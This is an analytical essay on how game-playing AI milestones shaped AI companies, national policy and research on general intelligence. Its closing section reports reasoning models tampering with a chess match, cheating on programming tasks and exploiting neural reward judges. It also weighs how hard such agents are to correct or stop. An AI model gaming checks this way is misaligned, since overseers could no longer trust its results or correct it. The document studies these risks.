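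In March 2014 Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, showed the TED conference a video of DeepMind's Atari program and said that computers had not been able to do such things before. The Verge mentioned the games in its headline about the interview, *Larry Page talks privacy, medical records, and machines mastering 8-bit video games*. Google had already bought DeepMind by then, so Page had a reason to promote its work.

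Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Demis Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, suggests other reasons for Google's purchase of DeepMind. According to *Book Review*, a post about the biography on the blog Millicosm, Musk owned a small stake in DeepMind and boasted about it to Page, which brought the company to Google's attention, and a bidding war followed. Companies were already competing for researchers because of the success of the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, and DeepMind had hired many good ones. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* treated the deal as part of a spending spree on robotics. The Atari program probably made DeepMind more attractive, but Google might well have bought it anyway.

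The ethics board was part of the same deal. The founders' motives for seeking it predate the Atari program, so the Atari results at most gave them more bargaining power. TechRadar's *Why DeepMind's triumph over humanity should both excite and terrify you* quotes a 2011 interview in which Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, said that technology would probably play a part in human extinction and called this his number one risk for the century. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's biography, describes another founder, Mustafa Suleyman, as the most eager to press Google for the board.

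The board achieved very little. Hassabis invited Musk to join it, and Mallaby describes a tense meeting at SpaceX. The Millicosm reviewer calls the plan a complete failure because no such committee exists today and Musk helped found a rival to DeepMind within two years.

### The Puerto Rico meeting and open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about advanced AI. It then published the open letter Stuart Russell had drafted, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". A few days later, Musk gave $10 million for such research.

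The letter's sentence on recent successes in AI lists speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, legged locomotion and question-answering, but no games. DeepMind's founders were among the signatories, so the organisers would have known about the Atari work, but they apparently didn't need it for their argument. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is a likelier influence. It had come out six months earlier, and Musk had publicly recommended it.

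### OpenAI's founding

OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015, before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in late January 2016. OpenAI therefore could not have been a response to public news of that win, though people sometimes describe it as a response to AlphaGo. The founders could have heard rumours, but nothing in their released emails suggests they did.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could almost definitely not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The founders worried about Google's money and about DeepMind's attempts to keep researchers from joining them. In November Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding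 instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. None of the released emails from 2015 mentions a game.

The Atari results may have contributed indirectly to OpenAI's founding, if they helped persuade Google to buy DeepMind and if Google's ownership of DeepMind led Altman and Musk to start a competitor. Only the second link has good evidence.

AlphaGo may have made the founders more anxious once it was public. On 22 February 2016, less than four weeks after the announcement, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it was obviously making major progress. He told Greg Brockman, another founder, to offer recruits more money. Musk very likely had AlphaGo in mind, but he did not name it. In April, six weeks after the match in Seoul, a journalist asked him to respond to criticism of his fears, and his example of AI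 going wrong was a Microsoft chatbot that had turned abusive.

### Dota 2 and the money for compute

The case for Dota 2 is much stronger, because OpenAI's founders discussed the project while they were making the decision. OpenAI (2024) says it learned from the work in 2017 that it would need far more compute than it had imagined. OpenAI published this while defending itself in court, and it wanted to show that it had needed to raise money as a business. But the emails it included date from 2017, before the court case, so they were not written to support its defense.

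On 12 June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, told Musk that each experiment on the one-against-one version of Dota already used more than 1,000 processor cores. He said the five-a-side game would need experiments at least ten times as large, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure compute was not a constraint. In July Sutskever asked to increase the number of GPUs from 600 to 5,000, which he expected to cost at most $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough for general AI.

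On the evening of 11 August, after OpenAI's bot had beaten leading professionals one-on-one, Musk wrote to the other founders: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." The email does not name the bot, and OpenAI blacked out part of it, but the bot's win is the only obvious candidate for the event he meant.

The Dota win was a trigger for OpenAI's for-profit plans rather than their cause, since discussion of them had already begun. Brockman's notes from 13 July record Musk saying that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure, and a week later Sutskever listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the coming tasks. Dota was also only one of OpenAI's reasons for wanting more compute. In his July email, Sutskever mentioned very large experiments at Google and Facebook, and claimed that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from another part of Google for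 AlphaGo.

The negotiations over a for-profit company broke down in September because Musk wanted more control than the others would give him. In January 2018 he said OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". This time he was reacting to a count of conference paper submissions, 83 of them from Google. Brockman defended OpenAI's record by writing that Dota and AlphaGo had validated self-play as a path to general AI. He counted only two major demonstrations of working systems in the previous five years, AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota bot. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, a month before OpenAI Five beat the world champions, so that match did not prompt the decision.

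These emails also show how a game result could make a safety-minded company both more worried about AI and more eager to build it quickly. Sutskever wrote in 2017 that within as little as four years a single overnight experiment might use enough compute for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Someone who believed this had reason to be frightened, but also to buy hardware before Google did. In his 2018 email, Brockman asked for a massive data centre and more work on safety, and said that it did not matter who won if everyone died.

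On the night the Dota 2 bot won, Musk praised the result on Twitter, then wrote that anyone who was not concerned about AI safety should be, because AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". The result did not change his opinion. He had compared AI to summoning a demon in 2014, and a month before the match he had told American state governors that it was a fundamental risk to civilisation. He also claimed that competitive video games were vastly more complex than chess and Go, which was misleading because the bot played only a cut-down version of Dota 2. Players soon beat it with odd tactics, although Sutskever had told Musk in July that this weakness was fixed.

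ChatGPT affected the companies more than any game did. Google rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Hassabis told Mallaby that this was "wartime" because OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". After AlphaGo, DeepMind's rivals had worried about falling behind in research, but ChatGPT had customers and threatened Google's main business.

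### South Korea

On 17 March 2016, two days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, South Korea's government announced about 1 trillion won (roughly $860 million) in AI funding over five years. Mark Zastrow reported in *Nature* that President Park Geun-hye called the country lucky because it had learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. The money was to support a new research institute with Samsung, Hyundai and other large companies.

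Park's statement confirms that the match affected the announcement, but the money may not all have been due to AlphaGo. Officials had reportedly been planning the institute already and brought the announcement forward, and governments often include older commitments in the total when they announce a large programme. The match plausibly made the programme bigger, but nobody can tell by how much without the earlier budget plans.

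The South Korean government concluded from AlphaGo's five-game match that the country needed more AI. People who feared losing control of the technology drew nearly the opposite lesson.

### China's "Sputnik moment"

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's business in China, called AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), which made the comparison famous. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 had shocked the United States into spending heavily on science and education. Lee also likened the Chinese government's AI plan of July 2017, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, to President Kennedy's call for a moon landing.

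Lee was well placed to see how Chinese investors and engineers reacted, but he did not write the plan. Somewhat better evidence comes from *The New York Times*, which reported in 2017 that two professors who had advised the government on AI described AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol in similar terms. The professors were close to the decision, but they were anonymous, and advisers who want money for their field have a reason to describe the defeat as a national shock.

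China's 2017 AI plan does not mention AlphaGo, and the government had already included AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" programme in July 2015, before AlphaGo had played any professional. It also published a three-year AI plan in May 2016. Jeffrey Ding of Oxford University set the 2017 plan within this longer history in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). Other observers noticed that the 2017 plan closely resembled reports on AI that the Obama White House had published in late 2016, which suggests that American policy may have influenced the plan as much as AlphaGo did.

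Chinese authorities told the country's media not to broadcast AlphaGo's May 2017 match against Ke Jie live, which is hard to fit into either account. If the government had wanted to use AlphaGo to rouse the country, it would presumably have let people watch, though officials may have been embarrassed that an American company beat a Chinese champion and still learned from it. Most likely, AlphaGo helped people inside the government who already wanted an AI plan. It may have made the plan earlier or more ambitious, but China would have had one anyway.

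On 21 July 2017, the day after China released its plan, Musk sent his OpenAI co-founders a news article about it. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and that this was perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI add a for-profit in 2018 and a government project later. If AlphaGo did speed up China's plan, it indirectly added to the pressure on OpenAI, whose founders had hoped to avoid a race.

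### Press and public

Journalists covering the Seoul match quickly turned to the risks of AI. For *Rise of the Machines*, written for the news agency AFP, Le Roux (2016) interviewed three experts after AlphaGo's third win. Russell said that unexpectedly fast progress made the question of the long-term outcome "more urgent", and that keeping powerful systems under human control would require an entirely new discipline. Anders Sandberg, who studied future technologies at Oxford, did not think this was the beginning of the end of humanity, provided people aimed for AI that was safe and not just capable. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI researcher in Paris, saw no reason to speak of fears and hoped for advances in health and space exploration.

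Russell and Sandberg had already worried about advanced AI for years, and AlphaGo gave them an audience. Sandberg warned against reading too much into such events. He compared them to the peaks of waves and said people should watch "the underlying flood" instead.

TechRadar's article, subheaded "immortality or extinction, probably this century", presented AlphaGo's win together with the 2015 open letter, OpenAI's founding and DeepMind's ethics board. Its dates were correct, but a reader who first learned of all four in March 2016 could easily have remembered AlphaGo's win as the start of concern about AI risk.

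In *Anthropomorphizing AlphaGo*, Nathaniel Ming Curran, Jingyi Sun and Joo-Wha Hong compared how far Chinese and American newspapers described the program as if it were a person. According to Paolo Bory's *Deep New* (2019), Deep Blue's 1997 match was presented as a struggle between human and machine, whereas DeepMind preferred a story in which AlphaGo helps people discover new ideas. Hassabis did tell reporters in Seoul that the result was not a defeat for humanity. Studies of media coverage like these can't show whether it changed readers' minds.

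To show that AlphaGo's victory changed public opinion, a survey would have to ask the same questions before and after the match. Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, reported a British Science Association survey in which 60% of people feared that AI would take over jobs and 36% that it would destroy humanity. The survey came out in the same week as the victory, so the two are often mentioned together, but a single survey cannot show a change. Conn also mentioned news reports that many South Koreans had become more afraid of AI. This is plausible because the match dominated the news there, but such reports are weaker evidence than a poll would be.

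In the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys, the share of people in the European Union with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in late 2014. It was 61% in March 2017, when the question covered AI as well as robots. The share therefore fell six points before AlphaGo and three points in the period that included it. The change in wording makes the last figure hard to compare with the earlier ones, but the results don't look like a sudden reaction to a Go match.

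Newspaper coverage supports the same conclusion. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of *New York Times* coverage and found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009 and that worries about losing control of it had grown in recent years. Both trends were well under way when AlphaGo played Lee. The match attracted attention, but there is no evidence that it led to a lasting rise in fear, at least outside South Korea.

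### The tenth anniversary

The match clearly affected Lee Sedol. He retired in 2019 and said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat. His tone had changed by the tenth anniversary. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that in March 2026 he returned to the Seoul hotel where he had played and said that people who had once competed with AI could now work with it to solve problems they had never solved alone. In a comment published with Hassabis's anniversary statement, he called AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future" that had shown humanity how the world was about to change.

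Hassabis said the match "sparked the modern AI revolution". This gives AlphaGo too much credit, since AlexNet had set off the race for talent four years earlier and today's language models grew mostly out of other work. He is more convincing about the match's effect on DeepMind, his own company. He writes that he knew as soon as AlphaGo won that its methods were ready for science, and DeepMind went on to build AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He had been interested in science before the match, but in March 2016 he was already telling reporters that similar algorithms might help to analyse complex diseases.

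In his statement, he looks forward to general AI and "a new golden age of scientific discovery" and does not discuss the danger of losing control. The Kyunghyang Shinmun columnist asked Google's Gemini about the brilliant moves that AlphaGo and Lee had played. It replied that AI gives the right answer without being able to explain it, while people learn new strategies from seeing it. The columnist wondered whether this was a cunning answer meant to reassure people, and found the thought chilling. Five months later, Hassabis gave up the daily running of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down, but will remain with the company* (2026).

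## Did mastering games say anything about general intelligence?

The game results were good evidence about learning methods, because they showed that one method could reach superhuman skill at many separate tasks, but they were poor evidence about general intelligence. The first AI systems that could each do many different tasks learned mainly from human text, an approach the game results had not suggested. Methods from game programs later helped train those systems further, and by September 2026 one of them could learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person.

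### The narrowness objection

Brundage's distinction between general methods and general systems, which he applied to Atari, fits AlphaGo even better. He pointed out that even AlphaGo's method was less general than it looked. David Silver and Aja Huang, two of its leading researchers, knew a great deal about computer Go, and that knowledge influenced the choice of policy and value networks and the order of training. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had simply run DQN on Go and got the same result. He wrote that systems that transfer what they learn from one task to another had "yet to have" their AlphaGo moment. An article in The Conversation after the Seoul match was more hopeful. It described most of AlphaGo's learning components as general-purpose modules, some close to existing tools for analysing images, and predicted that they would be used in self-driving cars and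 digital assistants.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to a stronger claim. DeepMind had written that AlphaGo Zero started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Marcus described a system's abilities as depending on four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and as little a as possible. AlphaGo Zero's programmers gave it tree search, the board, the rules, and network layers that can recognize a pattern wherever it appears. DQN was closer to a blank slate because it was given no rules or search. Marcus inferred from this difference that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra structure.

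Marcus thought AlphaZero's methods might work for other two-player games with exact rules, no element of chance and no hidden information, but saw no particular reason to expect them to work on other hard problems. A person who knows Go can play on a smaller board, try to lose on purpose or say whether a position is symmetrical. AlphaZero would have needed new training or programming to do any of these.

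DeepMind's results support Marcus on search but not on rules. AlphaGo Zero was much weaker without search. Marcus also expected that a system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than programs for either one had. Less than two years later, MuZero played both and learned its own substitute for the rules. It still used tree search, even for Atari, where Marcus had thought search was of little value.

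François Chollet of Google questioned whether skill at a game measures intelligence. He wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. A machine can play well without that ability, because its makers can give it skill through built-in knowledge, as IBM did for Deep Blue, or through practice, as OpenAI did by giving OpenAI Five 45,000 years' worth of Dota 2.

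Chollet used a lookup table to show how enough data can produce skill without general ability. Suppose a program stores a good action for each of a huge number of situations in a video game. When it meets a new situation, it takes the action stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, such a program could play any video game well, but it would need a new table for each game. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked much like this, coping with situations close to their training data and failing on others. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with and how much it practices.

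He overstated one of his examples. He called OpenAI Five very brittle because ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days, but it won more than 99% of its public games. His definition is also open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it.

The argument is still a good reason not to treat a superhuman Dota player as partway to general AI. It is less reassuring about danger, because skill gained through huge amounts of training works as well as any other kind. If a company could use millions of practice attacks to train a system to superhuman skill at breaking into computers, the system's inefficient learning would not make its attacks less harmful.

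### What a game gives a learner

How widely AI can gain skill through massive training depends on how many tasks resemble games. AlphaGo Zero's method requires a perfect simulator, a clear score and millions of quick trials, and most work lacks at least one of these. A teacher testing one lesson plan a day would need about 13,400 years to match AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games, and it would still be unclear each day how well the lesson had gone. Some tasks do come close to games, such as writing programs, which a computer can run and test within seconds, and writing formal proofs, which it can check with certainty.

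In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton largely accept this diagnosis. Silver led the AlphaGo research and Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson", so neither has reason to play down reinforcement learning. They write that the game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards.

### General systems came from text

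Language models avoided the need for a simulator by learning from text. During its main training, a language model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text. The text supplies the right answer, so every page provides hundreds of tests. People have written about almost everything, so a model that gets good at prediction also learns something about law, medicine and programming.

The leading game researchers were not looking to language models for general intelligence. In early 2018, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which would soon build GPT-3, still described self-play as a path to general AI. Brundage came closer to anticipating language models in 2016, when he asked whether people should be surprised if Google soon announced an assistant with great skill in language, trained partly on the company's massive datasets. He said the question was difficult to answer. Silver and Sutton acknowledge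 that researchers largely discarded learning from experience once language models proved able to do many different tasks. Theiemain method they kept was training on human comparisons, which OpenAI and DeepMind had first tested on Atari games and simulated robots.

Language models did not follow Marcus's plan either. He had listed ten things he thought AI might need built in, including representations of objects and causes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told him in a 2017 debate that none of the ten had to be innate. The success of language models supports LeCun's view, although human writing gives them a lot of the knowledge that Marcus wanted to build in.

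Chollet had a stronger case, at least for a while. His 2019 paper introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, of small puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples, so memorizing other puzzles should not help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that models trained only to predict text still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Scores rose when companies built models that reason at length in writing before they answer, and reinforcement learning is one way to produce such models.

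### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually clear demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a language model that had already trained on text and gave it no examples of good reasoning. Each step of the training that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming.
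2. A program checked every attempt. It compared the final answer with the known one or ran the model's code on test cases. Correct attempts earned a reward, and so did attempts that marked off the reasoning from the answer in the required way.
3. The program compared each attempt's reward r with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question.
4. Training made the text of better-than-average attempts more likely and the text of worse ones less likely.

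The comparison in the third step gives each attempt an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 have the right format. The format reward is then the same for every attempt and cancels out. Counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Correct attempts get an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and wrong ones get −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, no attempt is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from the question.

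The rest of the method is close to PPO, which OpenAI used for Dota 2, and it keeps PPO's limit on how far one update can change the policy. DeepSeek dropped the separate value function because the group's average score already serves as an estimate of the model's expected score. As in AlphaGo's first self-play stage, every step in an attempt gets the same credit, so useless steps on the way to a right answer get credit too.

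In 10,400 training steps, the model made about 5.3 million attempts, close to the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question. The model's reasoning also got much longer, although nobody had rewarded length, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Partway through training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often when it went back over a step in its reasoning.

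DeepSeek called this pure reinforcement learning, which is true only of the last stage. Before that stage, the model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing and could solve some of the problems. Reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a kind of reasoning the model never produces. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of such methods, cites a finding that random or even incorrect rewards worked about as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. For those models, the training must have mostly brought out existing abilities. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, would have learned nothing useful if DeepMind had picked the winners of its games at random.

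Like the game-playing systems, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was narrow. It did poorly at writing and general questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To make the more useful DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and further training on other tasks.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, is closer to AlphaGo. It writes proofs in Lean, a computer language for mathematics that checks every step, so proving a theorem resembles a one-player game. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is a step that Lean allows, and the player wins when nothing is left to prove.

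Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with Lean. Mathematics has no opponent to play against, so AlphaProof needed a supply of problems. DeepMind produced about 80 million by having a computer translate mathematical statements into Lean's language, according to Nature Asia (2025). A mistranslated statement can still be useful practice, because Lean checks the proof against the statement as translated.

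At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. But Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) notes that this took several days of computation, whereas contestants get nine hours. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues also acknowledge in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Nature, 2025) that the system had trouble with some other kinds of difficult problem.

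| | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random play and the rules of Go | A language model trained on human text | A language model and about 100,000 human proofs |
| Source of data | 4.9 million games against itself | About 5.3 million attempts at questions with known answers | About 100 million proofs of its own |
| Reward | Winning or losing | A correct answer in the right format | A proof that Lean accepts |
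| Search | Tree search before every move | None, though it can reconsider in writing | Tree search, as in AlphaZero |
| What it learns | Which moves to consider and who is winning | To write reasoning that leads to correct answers | Which proof steps to try |

All three systems learned from automatic checks of their results, and this part of the method used for games has proved general. Self-play has carried over less well. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was and the games stayed at the right level of difficulty. For language models, someone has to keep finding problems that they can solve only some of the time.

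### The "Era of Experience" and what AlphaGo lacked

Silver and Sutton expect learning from experience to spread far beyond mathematics and code. They divide recent AI into an era of simulation, which produced AlphaGo, an era of human data, which produced GPT-3, and an era of experience, which is just beginning. In the new era, an agent would keep learning for months or years instead of answering one question at a time. It would act through computers and instruments, and its rewards would come from the results of its actions rather than a person's opinion of its plan.

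Silver and Sutton's best argument is that an agent cannot discover a strategy that people fail to appreciate if people score its actions in advance. A system that learned from professionals' ratings, for example, would have learned not to play AlphaGo's move 37. The two therefore want to base rewards on measurements such as exam results, profits or a patient's resting heart rate.

Such measurements solve only one of the three problems, and only partly. They provide a score, but no simulator and no easy way to run many trials. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is an agent that tries to reduce global warming, with carbon dioxide levels as its reward. It would have only one atmosphere to practice on, and the atmosphere responds slowly. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents could learn to predict the effects of their actions and plan with those predictions, much as MuZero does. MuZero, however,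 could play as many real games as it needed to correct its predictions.

Hassabis, writing ten years after the Seoul match, named other things that AlphaGo lacked. He wrote that a general system has to understand the physical world, and he expects it to combine a world model like that of Google's Gemini, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialized tools such as AlphaFold. It should also be creative enough to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, whereas AlphaGo found a new strategy for an existing game. He concedes much of what the skeptics said, since in his account the breadth comes from Gemini, which learned from text, images, sound and video, and AlphaGo contributes only search and planning.

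### Unfamiliar games as a test

Researchers are also using games again to measure general ability. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test whether AI can learn games it has never seen. Each game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player can press a few keys or click on a square, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The foundation's own studio designed the games to be unlike existing ones and left out words, numbers and familiar symbols.

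The score rewards learning with few moves. If people complete a level in h actions and the AI takes a actions, the level is worth

(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that takes 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, finishing only the first three earns at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

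When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores come from a setup in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. Astra scored 99.9% on the same games with OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

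The two September figures caused confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the minimal setup. OpenAI had complained in July that this setup discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. The complaint is reasonable, because a person playing the game remembers their thoughts from one move to the next. But nobody has scores for the March models with similar features, so only the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% measures progress.

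This progress overturns part of the skeptics' case. Marcus had written that AlphaZero needed programmers to supply the rules of any new game, but Astra worked out the rules and goals for itself. With OpenAI's memory features, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Practice on each game cannot explain this skill, because Astra did not get millions of trials at each one. Chollet had accepted in 2019 that systems based on neural networks might one day generalize more strongly, and results on his foundation's test now suggest that they do.

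Practice on similar games might still explain some of it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles like those in a test, then train on the solutions. The foundation believes this happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not. On one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the numbering. The foundation deliberately made the secret games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but can't rule it out.

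The claim that humans can solve every game means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it. The score also counts only moves, not thinking. Astra learned efficiently by that measure, but its run in the minimal setup cost about $26,000, or some $475 for each of the 55 games. Human testers received about $13 per game and $5 more if they finished.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general AI. The games have fixed rules, no randomness and a definite end, so Astra has shown that it can learn a new closed problem quickly. This does not establish whether it could do the same in a new job, where nobody has set a goal that counts as winning.

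### Do worries about reward-seeking carry over?

AlphaGo could not have pursued a goal outside Go, because its inputs were board positions and its outputs were moves. A writer in The Conversation worried instead about a hypothetical digital assistant "as smart as AlphaGo" with goals of its own. Language models that learn from rewards are much closer to that assistant, and people disagree about how far the worry applies to them.

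The argument that lessons from game agents apply to general models starts with how those models learn. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and deliberately left the reasoning behind them unrestricted. This kind of training reinforces whatever passes the check, including specification gaming. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning because it had seen models exploit such judges during long training. It did use one to teach DeepSeek-R1 to be helpful, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage. A general model has also learned what tests and graders are and can often use a computer, so it has many more ways to cheat than a game agent.

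The opposing argument is that reward changes a network during training, but the network need not seek reward. AlphaProof's makers are known only to have made successful proof steps more likely, though TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* says they taught it "to want certain rewards". The CoinRun agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, but it learned to go right. Language models also get most of their habits from human writing, before any training with rewards begins. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code during the games, Astra built maps and route planners, and the testers saw no evidence that it tried to break out of its restricted environment.

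Training on rewards doesn't automatically produce a system that wants reward, so the second argument is correct on that point. But a model that has learned to pass checks by any available means can do harm without wanting reward, and reasoning models have already tampered with a chess match and cheated on programming tasks. The CoinRun agent isn't very reassuring either, because it learned a goal that nobody intended.

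Silver and Sutton propose that users' feedback should continually adjust the reward, so that people can find and correct a misaligned goal as the agent learns. DeepMind and OpenAI's Atari experiments give this some support, since agents stopped exploiting a learned reward when new judgments kept arriving throughout training. Correction would be harder with the agents Silver and Sutton want, which would pursue goals over months or years and take steps that may look harmful at first but pay off later. A user who sees such a step would have to decide whether it will pay off, as AlphaGo's move 37 did, or whether the agent needs to be stopped.
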